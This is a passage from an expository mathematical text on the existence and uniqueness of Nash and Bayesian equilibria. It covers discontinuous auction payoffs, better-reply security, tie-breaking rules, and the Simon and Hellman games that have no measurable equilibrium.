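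In a symmetric game with $n$ players, suppose that a player's marginal payoff falls at a rate of at least $\sigma$ as her own action rises, and changes by at most $\tau$ when one opponent's action moves by one unit. If all opponents change their strategies by at most $d$ at every type, her best response changes by at most $(n-1)\tau d/\sigma$. So if $(n-1)\tau < \sigma$, there is exactly one equilibrium, and repeated best responses converge to it from any starting point. This equilibrium must be symmetric, since exchanging players in an asymmetric equilibrium would produce a second one. In the lamp game, by contrast, the map from $c$ to $1 - c$ preserves distances, which is why repeated best responses can alternate forever.

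For asymmetric games, Su and Xu form the matrix with entries $\tau_{ij}/\sigma_i$ for $i \ne j$ and zeros on the diagonal, and require all its eigenvalues to be smaller than 1 in absolute value. Under this condition, one player can react strongly if another reacts weakly. In their two-player example, the off-diagonal entries are 2 and 2/5, so the eigenvalues are $\pm\sqrt{0.8}$.

Su and Xu also prove existence without this condition, using Schauder's theorem. It states that a continuous map from a closed convex subset of a Banach space into a compact part of that subset has a fixed point. They assume that marginal payoffs and beliefs about the others' types change at a bounded rate with a player's own type. All best responses then share a bound on how fast they vary, and by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem they lie in a compact set of continuous functions. Meirowitz had already used Schauder's theorem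 for Bayesian games, but remarked that such a common bound was either likely to fail or hard to verify. Su and Xu derive the bound from strong concavity.

If best responses also rise with a player's own type and with her rivals' strategies, then iterating best responses from the highest and lowest strategies leads to a greatest and a least equilibrium, both continuous and nondecreasing. The two coincide under the eigenvalue condition.

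That condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Su and Xu's example of quantity competition, three firms face the price $\alpha - \beta(a_1 + a_2 + a_3)$, and firm $i$ has cost $\theta_i a_i + \tfrac{c}{2} a_i^2$. Here $\tau = \beta$ and $\sigma = 2\beta + c$, so the condition holds for every $c > 0$. With $n$ firms, it becomes $c > (n-3)\beta$, which can fail for four or more. The equilibrium is still unique in that case because the matrix of derivatives of marginal payoffs is negative definite, which Ui had earlier shown to be sufficient. Su and Xu's two-player example violates Ui's condition, so neither condition implies the other.

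Tao and Xu (2025), in *Generalized Bayesian Nash Equilibrium with Continuous Type and Action Spaces*, extend the Schauder argument to games in which a player's available actions depend on her type and on her rivals' actions. They prove uniqueness under a monotonicity condition if the available actions depend only on her own type, and show that uniqueness can fail otherwise. For example, if two firms share a fixed capacity and each wants as much of it as possible, every division of the full capacity is an equilibrium, but only the equal division is symmetric.

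## Discontinuous payoffs in auctions and contests

The existence theorem for infinitely many types requires payoffs that are continuous in actions, but payoffs in an auction jump at ties. In the examples below, bids lie between 0 and 1, and a fair coin breaks ties. Unless stated otherwise, the auctions are first-price, so the winner pays her own bid.

Suppose a bidder values the object at 1 and knows that her only rival will bid 0.5. Her payoff from bidding $b$ is

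$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } b < 0.5, \\ 1/4 & \text{if } b = 0.5, \\ 1 - b & \text{if } b > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

The bidder wants to bid just above 0.5, but there is no smallest number above 0.5. Her payoff can come as close to 1/2 as she likes without reaching it, so her set of best responses is empty.

The best-response correspondence does not have a closed graph either. Suppose the rival's bid is uniform between $0.5$ and $0.5 + 1/k$, where $k \ge 4$. Her best response is then $0.5 + 1/k$, which always wins. As $k$ grows, both players' strategies converge to bidding 0.5, and her payoff approaches 1/2. At the limit, however, her payoff is only 1/4, and bidding 0.5 is not a best response to 0.5.

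### Auctions with an equilibrium and an auction without one

An equilibrium may exist anyway. Suppose one bidder's value is 1, her rival's is 0.5, and both values are known. In one equilibrium, she bids 0.5 and the rival chooses a bid uniformly between 0 and 0.5. If she bid $b$ below 0.5, she would win with probability $2b$ and get $2b(1-b)$, which is less than the 1/2 she gets by bidding 0.5. The rival could win only by paying at least his value, so he can't gain by changing his bid.

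In the standard symmetric example, two bidders have independent values uniform on $[0,1]$, and each bids half her value. Against this strategy, a bidder with value $t$ who bids $b \le 1/2$ wins with probability $2b$, so her expected payoff is $2b(t-b)$, which is largest at $b = t/2$. Ties have probability zero in this equilibrium, so expected payoffs are continuous there. But expected payoffs jump at other strategies, such as "always bid 0.5", and Kakutani's theorem requires the best-response correspondence to have a closed graph on the whole strategy set.

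Olszewski and Siegel credit Lebrun with an example of a first-price auction that has no equilibrium, even in randomized strategies. Bidder 1's value is 0, and bidder 2's is uniform on $[0,1]$.

1. If bidder 1 always bids 0, bidder 2 has no best response at any value $t > 0$. Bidding 0 gives him $t/2$, and a tiny positive bid gives him almost $t$, but no bid gives him $t$.
2. So bidder 1 must make positive bids with positive probability. She can guarantee herself 0 by bidding 0, and winning with a positive bid costs her money, so almost all her positive bids must lose for certain. Let $b$ be one of them. Then bidder 2 bids more than $b$ with probability 1.
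3. Because almost all of bidder 1's positive bids lose for certain, bidder 2 always wins, and he pays more than $b$. When his value is below $b$, he therefore loses money, although he could get at least 0 by bidding 0. This contradicts equilibrium.

The bidder with value 0.5 could deter lower bids by randomizing just below his value, but a bidder with value 0 cannot because there are no allowed bids below his value.

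A symmetric auction can also lack an equilibrium. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two bidders has value 0, and the other's value is drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. Each bidder can infer her role from her value. In any equilibrium, one bidder's behavior at value 0 and the other's at positive values would form an equilibrium of Lebrun's auction, which has none, so this auction has no equilibrium, symmetric or not. The example depends on the correlation between the values. If each bidder's value is instead independently 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise uniform on $[0,1]$, bidding $t^2/(2+2t)$ at value $t$ is a symmetric equilibrium.

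### Better-reply security

Reny (1999), in *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria*, replaced continuity with a condition called better-reply security. Let $\sigma$ be a strategy profile, and call $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$ a limit payoff vector at $\sigma$ if the players' payoffs converge to $u$ along some profiles that converge to $\sigma$. If payoffs jump at $\sigma$, there may be several such vectors. A game is better-reply secure if, for every profile $\sigma$ that is not an equilibrium and every limit payoff vector $u$ at $\sigma$, some player $i$ has a strategy $r_i$ and a number $\eta > 0$ such that

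$$U_i(r_i, \sigma'_{-i}) > u_i + \eta \quad \text{for all } \sigma'_{-i} \text{ close enough to } \sigma_{-i}.$$

Reny proved that a better-reply secure game has an equilibrium if strategy sets are compact and convex and each player's payoff is bounded and quasiconcave in her own strategy. Behavioral strategies satisfy the convexity and quasiconcavity requirements. If payoffs are continuous, the game is better-reply secure because $U(\sigma)$ is the only limit payoff vector and any profitable deviation stays profitable when the others' strategies change slightly.

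Better-reply security can replace the closed graph in ensuring that limits of equilibria are equilibria. Suppose that equilibria $\sigma^k$ converge to $\sigma$ and their payoffs converge to $u$. If $\sigma$ were not an equilibrium, some player $i$ could get more than $u_i + \eta$, for some $\eta > 0$, against every profile near $\sigma$, including $\sigma^k$ for large $k$. But her payoff at $\sigma^k$ is close to $u_i$, so $\sigma^k$ would not be an equilibrium.

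Reny's paper also contains results on symmetric equilibria. We can prove one version with Brouwer's theorem alone, using the payoff $U(r,s)$ from playing $r$ when all the others play $s$:

> Let $S$ be a nonempty compact convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff space, and let $U(r,s)$ be bounded and linear in $r$. Suppose that for every $s$ that is not a symmetric equilibrium strategy, and every limit $u$ of the payoffs $U(s',s')$ as $s'$ approaches $s$, there are $r$ in $S$ and $\eta > 0$ with $U(r,s') > u + \eta$ for all $s'$ close enough to $s$. Then the game has a symmetric equilibrium.

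Suppose there were no symmetric equilibrium. For each $s$, let $u$ be the largest limit payoff and choose $r$ and $\eta$ as in the condition. All $s'$ near $s$ satisfy $U(s',s') < u + \eta$, so they also satisfy

$$U(r, s') > U(s', s').$$

Thus a single strategy $r$ beats $s'$ for every $s'$ in a neighbourhood of $s$. By compactness, finitely many such neighbourhoods $N_1, \dots, N_m$ cover $S$. Let $r_1, \dots, r_m$ be the corresponding strategies. Choose continuous weights $\varphi_j(s) \ge 0$ that sum to 1, with $\varphi_j(s) = 0$ outside $N_j$, and define

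$$f(s) = \sum_j \varphi_j(s)\, r_j.$$

This function is continuous and maps the set of weighted averages of $r_1, \dots, r_m$ into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, it has a fixed point $s_0$. Every $r_j$ with positive weight at $s_0$ satisfies $U(r_j, s_0) > U(s_0, s_0)$. Since $U$ is linear in the first argument, averaging these inequalities gives $U(s_0, s_0) > U(s_0, s_0)$, a contradiction.

The proof needs only a better reply that remains better when $s$ changes slightly. It doesn't use the set of best responses, which may be empty. In asymmetric games, different players may have the better replies at different profiles, and Reny's proof instead approximates the payoffs by continuous ones.

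Lebrun's auction violates better-reply security when both bidders bid 0. If bidder 2 bids $1/k$ instead, payoffs converge to $(0, 1/2)$ as $k$ grows. Bidder 1 cannot get more than 0, and bidder 2 cannot get more than his average value, 1/2. The game with left, right and numbers, in the version where naming 1 gives 0, violates the symmetric condition for the same reason. If both players name $1 - 1/k$, their payoffs converge to 1, and no strategy gives more than 1.

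### Weaker conditions and intransitive preferences

A game can violate better-reply security for reasons that have nothing to do with incentives. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2019), in *Nash and Bayes–Nash equilibria in strategic-form games with intransitivities*, give an example in which two players choose numbers between 0 and 1. Player 1 gets one point if she chooses 1, and another point if player 2 chooses 0. Player 2 always gets 0. Player 1 should choose 1, and any choice by player 2 then gives an equilibrium. But at the profile $(0,0)$, player 1 gets 1, and she can't guarantee more than 1 if player 2 may move slightly away from 0.

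The weaker condition, surrogate better-reply security, lets us compare the deviation's payoff with the payoff at the same nearby profile, as the last proof did. In the example, choosing 1 instead of a smaller number raises player 1's payoff by 1, whatever player 2 does.

The same condition covers players whose preferences do not come from a payoff function. Let $\phi_i(x,y)$ measure how strongly player $i$ prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$, with $\phi_i(x,y) = -\phi_i(y,x)$. For a player with payoff function $u_i$, $\phi_i(x,y) = u_i(x) - u_i(y)$. For a committee that votes by majority, $\phi_i(x,y)$ could be the number of members who prefer $x$ minus the number who prefer $y$, and the committee's preferences may be cyclic. Games with such preferences are called skew-symmetric because of this property of $\phi_i$, and their players need not be interchangeable. The 2019 paper proves that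 behavioral-strategy equilibria exist in a class of skew-symmetric Bayesian games with discontinuities.

Bhowmik and Yannelis (2025), in *Carathéodory-Type Selection and Random Fixed Point Theorems for Discontinuous Correspondences*, also build a proof from better replies. They use the set of actions that player $i$ strictly prefers to her current one, given the state of the world $\omega$ and the profile $x$. They assume that whenever this set is nonempty at $x$, the sets at all nearby profiles contain the values of a lower hemicontinuous correspondence, meaning one where every point of its value at a profile is a limit of points in its values at nearby profiles. With some further measurability conditions, they can then select one better action that depends continuously on $x$ and measurably on $\omega$.

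For Bayesian games, the proof uses a new correspondence that gives the selected better action in states where a player has one, and her whole action set in all other states. This correspondence satisfies the hypotheses of the Fan–Glicksberg theorem, so it has a fixed point. At a fixed point, a player is already playing the selected action in almost every state where she has a better one. That action would have to be strictly better than itself, which is impossible, so the states where any player has a better action have total probability zero.

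The theorem for players with different information allows countably many players, but each player's information must be a finite or countable partition of the states. Each player's payoff must also be concave in their own action. A concave function on an interval is continuous except possibly at the endpoints, so the theorem does not apply to a bidder whose payoff jumps when her own bid passes 0.5.

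### Conditions on payoffs instead of strategies

Better-reply security is hard to check in a Bayesian game because it concerns limits of whole strategies, but it follows from two simpler properties, payoff security and upper semicontinuity of the sum of the players' payoffs. A game is payoff secure if, for every profile $\sigma$, player $i$ and $\varepsilon > 0$, player $i$ has a strategy that gives her more than $U_i(\sigma) - \varepsilon$ against all $\sigma'_{-i}$ near $\sigma_{-i}$. The sum of payoffs is upper semicontinuous if it never drops at a limit.

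A short argument shows why these properties suffice in a symmetric game. The payoff $U(s,s)$ is $1/n$ of the sum of the players' payoffs, so no limit payoff at $s$ exceeds $U(s,s)$. If $s$ is not a symmetric equilibrium strategy, some strategy gets more than $U(s,s)$ against $s$. By payoff security, some strategy gets almost as much against every strategy near $s$. The symmetric condition therefore holds.

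In their 2018 paper, Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean derive both properties from conditions on the original payoffs $u_i(a,t)$. They call a Bayesian game uniformly payoff secure if, for every player $i$, pure strategy $s_i$ and $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a pure strategy $s_i^*$ such that for all $t$ and $a_{-i}$,

$$u_i(s_i^*(t_i), a'_{-i}, t) > u_i(s_i(t_i), a_{-i}, t) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } a'_{-i} \text{ close enough to } a_{-i}.$$

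A Bayesian game has an equilibrium if it is uniformly payoff secure, the sum of payoffs is upper semicontinuous in actions for each type profile, and the prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the product of its marginals.

The theorem is easy to apply to firms that choose quantities and pay a fixed cost only if they produce. A firm's profit jumps down as soon as its output is positive, so profits are upper semicontinuous. If the market price is continuous in total output, each firm's profit is continuous in its rivals' outputs, and every strategy can serve as its own $s_i^*$.

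In a common-value auction, where the object is worth the same to everyone, the sum of payoffs is the object's value minus the payments and doesn't depend on who wins. But uniform payoff security may fail because one replacement strategy has to work against all types. Suppose the object's value is the average of two bidders' signals, and a bidder with signal 0.5 ties at a bid of 0.5. If her rival's signal is 0.9, the object is worth 0.7, and slightly lowering her bid reduces her payoff from 0.1 to 0. If his signal is 0.1, the object is worth 0.3, and slightly raising her bid reduces her payoff from $-0.1$ to about $-0.2$. She could choose a safe direction if she knew his signal, but neither direction is safe in both cases. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean therefore assume that whether a bidder prefers to win or lose does not depend on the others' types or bids. This covers common-value versions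 of the all-pay auction, in which everybody pays their bid, and of the war of attrition.

Wei He and Nicholas Yannelis published a similar theorem in 2016 and applied it to all-pay auctions with a common value. They adapted a condition called disjoint payoff matching. It requires that a player can replace any action with a sequence of actions that does at least as well in the limit, and that no opposing action causes the payoff to jump at infinitely many actions in the sequence. In an all-pay auction, a bidder can replace a bid $b$ with the sequence $b + 1/k$, since a given rival bid can tie with at most one of these bids.

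### Breaking ties in one's own favour

Olszewski and Siegel weaken these conditions for games in which payoffs jump only when players choose the same action. They assume independent types and compare two totals at a profile $\sigma$ where payoffs jump. The first is an upper bound on the players' total payoff if all their strategies changed slightly. The second is the sum of the payoffs each player could get by slightly changing only her own strategy.

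For the upper bound, they choose an upper semicontinuous function $W(a,t)$ that is at least $\sum_i u_i(a,t)$ everywhere. Let $\sigma_i^\varepsilon$ be a deviation for player $i$ that costs her at most $\varepsilon$ and makes her payoff continuous in the others' strategies. A game has improving deviations if, whenever some payoff is discontinuous at $\sigma$, there is an $\varepsilon > 0$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma[W] < \sum_i U_i(\sigma_i^\varepsilon, \sigma_{-i}).$$

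This implies better-reply security. Since $W$ is upper semicontinuous, the entries of any limit payoff vector $u$ at $\sigma$ sum to at most $\mathbb{E}_\sigma[W]$. Some player $i$ therefore gets more than $u_i$ from her deviation. By continuity, she still does when the others' strategies change slightly. When the deviations avoid all ties that matter, Olszewski and Siegel call the condition favorable tie-breaking.

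Consider an all-pay auction between two bidders with independent private values $x_1$ and $x_2$, both positive with probability 1. If they tie at $b$, the relevant totals are:

| How the tie is resolved | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---:|
| By a fair coin | $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) - 2b$ |
| In favour of the higher value, which gives $W$ | $\max\{x_1, x_2\} - 2b$ |
| By each bidder in turn, raising her bid slightly | almost $x_1 + x_2 - 2b$ |

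The last total exceeds $W$ by almost $\min\{x_1, x_2\}$, which is positive, so an equilibrium exists. (A bidder at the highest possible bid cannot go higher, but she does better by bidding 0 if that bid exceeds every value.) The 2018 theorem does not cover this auction, because the sum of payoffs drops at a tie between unequal values and is therefore not upper semicontinuous. The argument fails if one bidder's value is always 0, since the minimum is then 0. In that case the all-pay version of Lebrun's example has no equilibrium, because bidder 1 must bid 0. Olszewski and Siegel prove existence for a much more general class of contests, with several prizes whose values may depend on everyone's signals, as long as no bidder has the lowest type, 0, with positive probability.

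For first-price auctions with a common value, the direction of the deviation depends on the rivals' strategies. A bidder who has tied raises her bid if the object is worth more than the bid on average, given the tie, and lowers it if the object is worth less. The value rises strictly with her own signal, so at most one type is indifferent at each bid. This solves the problem with the average of two signals.

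In some location games, jumps in a firm's payoff cancel on average. Suppose customers are spread evenly along a street from 0 to 1 and buy from the nearest of three firms. Firms 1 and 2 are both at 1/2, and firm 3 is at either end with equal probability. When firm 3 is at 0, firm 1's share is 3/8, but it jumps to about 1/2 if firm 1 moves slightly right and to about 1/4 if it moves slightly left. When firm 3 is at 1, the directions are reversed, so firm 1's average share stays at about 3/8 whichever way it moves. Olszewski and Siegel ignore ties of this kind in their version of the condition for such games.

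### Private values and the use of symmetry

First-price auctions with private values can violate all these conditions even when they have an equilibrium. In the earlier example with known values 0.5 and 1, consider the tie where both bidders bid 0.5. If the bidder with value 1 bids slightly more, the payoffs are close to $(0, 1/2)$, so $W$ must be at least 1/2 at the tie. But the bidder with value 0.5 cannot gain by outbidding a rival who bids 0.5, and the bidder with value 1 can get close to 1/2 but not 1/2 itself. Olszewski and Siegel give this example in general form and note that better-reply security fails too.

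The failure occurs at an asymmetric profile. If we want only a symmetric equilibrium, we can ignore such profiles. Let two bidders' values be independent draws from one distribution on $[0,1]$ in which no single value has positive probability. Suppose both use a strategy $s$ under which they tie at some bid $b$ with positive probability. When they tie, nearby common strategies can give them at most $\max\{x_1, x_2\} - b$ in total. A bidder who deviates alone can raise her bid slightly if her value is above $b$ and lower it slightly otherwise. The two bidders' payoffs from such deviations sum to almost

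$$\max\{x_1 - b,\, 0\} + \max\{x_2 - b,\, 0\}.$$

This is never less than $\max\{x_1, x_2\} - b$, and it is greater if both values are above $b$ or both are below $b$. Given a tie at $b$, the two values are independent draws from the same distribution, so one of these cases has positive probability. Each bidder's deviation therefore gives her strictly more than any limit payoff at $s$. If ties have probability zero under $s$, payoffs are continuous at $s$, and a bidder with a profitable deviation can adjust it slightly to avoid ties. The symmetric version of better-reply security therefore holds, so the auction has a symmetric equilibrium.

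The argument also shows what goes wrong in the symmetric version of Lebrun's auction. When both bidders bid 0, exactly one of the tied values is above 0, so the two totals are equal.

### Making the tie-breaking rule part of the solution

Lebrun's auction has an equilibrium if bidder 2 wins all ties, because both bidders can then bid 0. *Existence of Equilibrium in Auctions and Discontinuous Bayesian Games* (Jackson and Swinkels, 1999) develops this idea by letting the tie-breaking rule depend on the players' private information. Leo Simon and William Zame obtained similar results independently, and the four published a joint paper in 2002.

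The following example simplifies theirs and uses specific numbers. The object is worth $0.2t + 0.8q$ to a bidder, where $t$ is her own and $q$ is the same for both bidders. The common part $q$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each bidder independently learns $q$ with probability 0.95, in which case her $t$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Otherwise she does not learn $q$, and her $t$ is 0. The auction is second-price, so the highest bidder wins and pays the other's bid.

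An informed bidder can do no better than bid her value, which is 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. An uninformed bidder expects the object to be worth 0.4. But if she bids 0.2 or more, she sometimes wins against an informed rival who bids 0.2 because he knows that $q = 0$. She then pays 0.2 for something worthless to her. This costs her at least 0.02375 on average, and she can gain at most 0.02 from beating uninformed rivals, so she bids below 0.2.

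At bids below 0.2, an uninformed bidder always wants to beat an uninformed rival, because she pays less than 0.2 for an object worth 0.4 on average. Both want to bid as close to 0.2 as possible without reaching it, and they can't both win for certain. The auction therefore has no equilibrium in which informed bidders bid their values. It has trivial equilibria, such as one bidder always bidding 1 and the other always bidding 0.

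On a fine grid, there is a sensible equilibrium in which informed bidders with positive values bid one step below their value and uninformed bidders bid two steps below 0.2. As the grid becomes finer, the bids of uninformed bidders and of informed bidders with value 0.2 both converge to 0.2. In the finite auctions, an informed bidder with value 0.2 outbids an uninformed bidder, but in the limit their bids tie and a coin toss would decide between them.

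Jackson and Swinkels restore the missing distinction by letting bidders announce their private information when they tie. A bidder who claims to be informed beats one who claims to be uninformed, and a coin toss decides between bidders who make the same claim. Uninformed bidders can then bid exactly 0.2 and tell the truth. If they lied, they would gain 0.005 on average by winning more ties against uninformed rivals, but lose 0.02375 by winning worthless objects from informed rivals.

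Communication is necessary because the auctioneer cannot see who is informed and can no longer infer it from the bids. In a three-bidder version of the example, no tie-breaking rule that ignores private information gives a sensible equilibrium.

Jackson and Swinkels prove that the enlarged game has an equilibrium in which all players announce their types truthfully. They assume that the prior has a continuous density with respect to the product of its marginals and that the possible outcomes at a tie form a compact convex set that varies upper hemicontinuously with actions. For a large class of private-value auctions with atomless value distributions, they also show that ties never matter in the equilibrium they find, so the same bids are an equilibrium under the ordinary tie-breaking rule, even if the bidders are not symmetric. The class includes multi-unit auctions and double auctions,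 in which sellers also submit prices.

### First-price auctions with interdependent values

In 2023, Olszewski and Siegel wrote that the general existence problem for first-price auctions with interdependent values and correlated signals was open. Values are interdependent if one bidder's signal affects what the object is worth to another, as in the drilling-rights example. Earlier work had settled special cases, including affiliated signals and some auctions with two bidders.

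Such auctions combine the difficulties of private and common values. The sum of payoffs depends on who wins a tie, as with private values, and a bidder may want to win against some rival types and lose against others, as with common values. The announcement game still has an equilibrium under Jackson and Swinkels's conditions, but how ties are broken may matter in that equilibrium, so it need not give an equilibrium of the ordinary auction. Jackson and Swinkels called it an open question how far their method extends beyond private values.

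Any existence result needs some restriction on signals. Jackson and Swinkels recount an example by Maskin and Riley of a first-price auction with no equilibrium. Two bidders have independent signals $t_1$ and $t_2$, each equal to 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. The object is worth $3 + t_i - 2t_j$ to bidder $i$, so a high signal raises the object's value to the bidder who has it and lowers its value to her rival.

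## Bayesian games with no equilibrium

A Bayesian game can lack an equilibrium even if its payoffs do not jump at ties. Payoffs are automatically continuous in actions when every player has finitely many actions, yet some Bayesian games with two or three players, two actions each and bounded payoffs have no equilibrium. Their priors have no density with respect to the product of their marginals, so the existence theorem for infinitely many types does not apply. These games are asymmetric, but assigning the roles at random turns each into a symmetric game with no symmetric equilibrium.

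Below, a state is a complete outcome of the lottery, and a player's type is the set of states she cannot tell apart.

### Simon's three-player game

Simon, in *Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Equilibria*, constructed the first such game in 2003. Chance tosses a fair coin for every integer, positive and negative, so a state is a two-sided sequence $x = (\dots, x_{-1}, x_0, x_1, \dots)$ of the letters $a$ and $b$. Let $\rho$ reflect the sequence about position 0, and let $\tau$ reflect it about the point midway between positions 0 and 1:

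$$(\rho x)_i = x_{-i}, \qquad (\tau x)_i = x_{1-i}.$$

Player 1 cannot distinguish $x$ from $\rho x$ and considers them equally likely. Players 2 and 3 cannot distinguish $x$ from $\tau x$. These links join the states into chains:

```
 ... --τ--  x  --ρ--  ρx  --τ--  τρx  --ρ--  ρτρx  --τ-- ...
```

Applying $\rho$ and then $\tau$ shifts the sequence by one place, and almost every chain is infinite in both directions.

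Each player goes left or right. Players 2 and 3 want to match player 1, who wants to avoid them. Player 2 also prefers left and player 3 prefers right, so in equilibrium at least one of them goes to her favourite side for certain. We can therefore describe their joint behaviour by a single number $\varphi$. It is 0 when both go to their favourite sides. When $\varphi$ is a positive whole number $m$, player 2 goes left for certain and player 3 goes left with probability $1 - 3^{-m}$. Negative values swap the two players and swap left and right. Both players go left for certain when $\varphi = \infty$, and right for certain when $\varphi = -\infty$.

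If players 2 and 3 go to the same side, player 1 gets 1 for going to the other side and $-1$ for joining them. If both go to their favourite sides, player 1 gets 1 for going left when $x_0 = a$ or right when $x_0 = b$, and 0 otherwise. If both go to their less favoured sides, player 1 gets 0. With these payoffs, player 1 is indifferent exactly when

$$\varphi(x) + \varphi(\rho x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_0 = a, \\ -1 & \text{if } x_0 = b. \end{cases}$$

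For example, let $x_0 = a$, $\varphi(x) = 0$ and $\varphi(\rho x) = 1$. Going left gives $1$ at $x$ and $-1/3$ at $\rho x$, while going right gives $0$ at $x$ and $2/3$ at $\rho x$, so both average $1/3$.

Equilibria are easy to find on a single infinite chain. Suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin at every state, and choose any number for $\varphi$ at one state. Players 2 and 3 behave the same way at $x$ and $\tau x$, so the displayed equation determines $\varphi$ at every other state of the chain. Simon proves more generally that an equilibrium exists on every countable piece of such a game, by taking a limit of equilibria on finite pieces.

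To get a strategy for the whole game, we have to choose a starting value on each of uncountably many chains. No choice gives a measurable function. Write $x^{(k)}$ for the sequence shifted by $k$ places. Applying the equation twice gives

$$\varphi(x^{(2)}) - \varphi(x) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } x_{-1} = a \text{ and } x_0 = b, \\ -2 & \text{if } x_{-1} = b \text{ and } x_0 = a, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

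So $\varphi$ follows a random walk along the chain. If $\varphi$ were measurable, there would be a number $M$ such that $|\varphi(x)| \le M$ with probability above 0.9. Shifting a sequence of fair coin tosses does not change its distribution, so the same would hold for $\varphi(x^{(2k)})$ for every $k$. With probability above 0.8, $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(x^{(2k)})$ would differ by at most $2M$. But their difference is a sum of $k$ independent steps and has standard deviation $\sqrt{2k}$, so the probability that it stays within $2M$ tends to zero.

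The walk arises because player 1's payoffs depend on $x_0$. If the right side of the equation were always 1, $\varphi = 1/2$ everywhere would be a measurable solution.

This argument covers the chains on which player 1 mixes and $\varphi$ is finite. Shifts are ergodic, meaning that any measurable set of sequences they leave unchanged has probability 0 or 1. These chains therefore have total probability 0, since we have just ruled out 1. Simon shows that on almost all the remaining chains, either player 1's action or the common action of players 2 and 3 alternates between left and right with each shift. A shift exchanges the sequences with "left" and those with "right", so the two sets have equal probability. Shifts by two places leave each set unchanged and are also ergodic, so each set has probability 0 or 1, and both must therefore have probability 0.

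### Hellman's two-player game

Simon's game does have approximate equilibria, in which no type can gain more than a small $\varepsilon$ by deviating. *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria* (Hellman, 2012) constructs a game that has no approximate equilibria either, starting from an example by Yehuda Levy in which each generation plays against the next.

A state is a pair $(n, x)$. The number $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ has probability $2^{-n}$, and $x = (x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$ is a sequence of independent signs, each equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$. The state's successor is $(n+1, (x_1, x_2, \dots))$. Player O is active when $n$ is odd, and player E is active when $n$ is even. An inactive player receives a payoff of 0.

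The active player at a state cannot distinguish it from its two possible predecessors, but she is inactive there, so only the state itself matters to her choice. At that state, her opponent has the type that is active at the successor. We can therefore think of a separate agent at each state, who plays against the agent at the next one. Up to a constant factor, her expected payoffs are:

| Agent's action | $x_0 = 1$, next plays U | $x_0 = 1$, next plays D | $x_0 = -1$, next plays U | $x_0 = -1$, next plays D |
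|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| U | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

When the successor plays a pure action, an agent with $x_0 = 1$ wants to match it, and an agent with $x_0 = -1$ wants to mismatch it.

Hellman deduces nonexistence from Levy's example, but we can also prove it directly. Suppose the players use measurable strategies under which no agent can gain more than 0.01 by deviating. We call an agent decided if she plays one of her actions with probability at least 0.9. Two agents whose sequences differ only in the first sign have the same successor. Let $q$ be the probability that this successor plays U. The payoffs from U and D differ by $|q - 0.3|$ for one agent and by $|q - 0.7|$ for the other. An agent for whom the difference is at least 0.2 plays the worse action with probability at most 0.05, since otherwise she could gain more than 0.01, so she is decided.

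1. If the successor is decided, both differences are at least 0.2, so both agents are decided.
2. If the successor is undecided, at least one difference is still at least 0.2, so at least one of the two agents is decided.

The share of undecided agents at $n$ is therefore at most half the share at $n+1$, a quarter of the share at $n+2$, and so on, which means it is zero.

Now let $c_n(x)$ be $1$ if the agent at $(n,x)$ mostly plays U and $-1$ if she mostly plays D. The rule of matching or doing the opposite gives

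$$c_n(x) = x_0\, c_{n+1}(x_1, x_2, \dots) = x_0 x_1\, c_{n+2}(x_2, x_3, \dots) = \cdots$$

Changing any one sign of $x$ therefore reverses $c_n(x)$. In effect, the agent would have to know whether an infinite sequence contains an even or an odd number of minus signs. If $c_n$ were measurable, we could guess it correctly with probability above 0.9 from the first $k$ signs, for some $k$. But changing the next sign reverses $c_n$ without changing the guess, so every such guess is right exactly half the time, and $c_n$ is not measurable.

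As in Simon's game, nonmeasurable equilibria exist. Choosing U or D at one state in each connected group of states produces one, because the rule then determines all the other actions in the group. Hellman points out that small changes in payoffs or beliefs do not restore a measurable equilibrium.

### Ex ante approximate equilibria

The proof limits how much each type can gain by deviating. If we limit only the average gain, Hellman's game has approximate equilibria. To construct one, choose a large $N$, let all agents with $n \ge N$ play U, and let the earlier agents respond optimally, working backwards from $N - 1$. Only agents with $n \ge N$ can gain, and their states have total probability $2^{1-N}$.

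Simon and Tomkowicz (2018), in *A Bayesian Game without $\epsilon$-equilibria*, compare such a set of badly behaved types to a firewall. Their own game has three players and rules out ex ante approximate equilibria too. Its states contain an infinite binary tree with a fair random bit at every node. Removing the root leaves two independent trees of the same kind, $x'$ and $x''$. The payoffs lead one player to choose an action $c(x)$, either 0 or 1, by the rule

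$$c(x) = x_{\text{root}} + c(x') + c(x'') \pmod 2.$$

The other two players pass on to the tree $x$ what the first player does at $x'$ and $x''$. Simon and Tomkowicz show that in any measurable profile where no player can gain more than $1/1000$ on average, the rule fails with probability at most 0.004. Payoffs in this game go up to 2,000, so the tolerance is very small by comparison, but any positive tolerance is enough to show that for some $\varepsilon > 0$ there is no measurable $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

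A short calculation shows why a measurable strategy cannot follow the rule even this closely. Let $F = (-1)^{c}$, and let $b_k$ be the root mean square of the expected value of $F$ given the top $k$ levels of the tree. If these levels say nothing about $c$, then $b_k = 0$, and if they determine it, then $b_k = 1$. If the rule always held, $F(x)$ would be a random sign times $F(x')F(x'')$. The subtrees are independent, so $b_0 = 0$ and $b_{k+1} = b_k^2$. If the rule fails with probability at most $\delta$, then

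$$b_0 \le 2\delta, \qquad b_{k+1} \le b_k^2 + 2\sqrt{\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.004$, induction gives $b_k \le 0.15$ for every $k$. But if $c$ is measurable, $b_k$ tends to 1, because enough levels of the tree nearly determine $c$. In Hellman's game, each action depends on only one successor, so nothing is squared and small errors can add up. This is why a firewall works there.

### Why nonmeasurable strategies do not help

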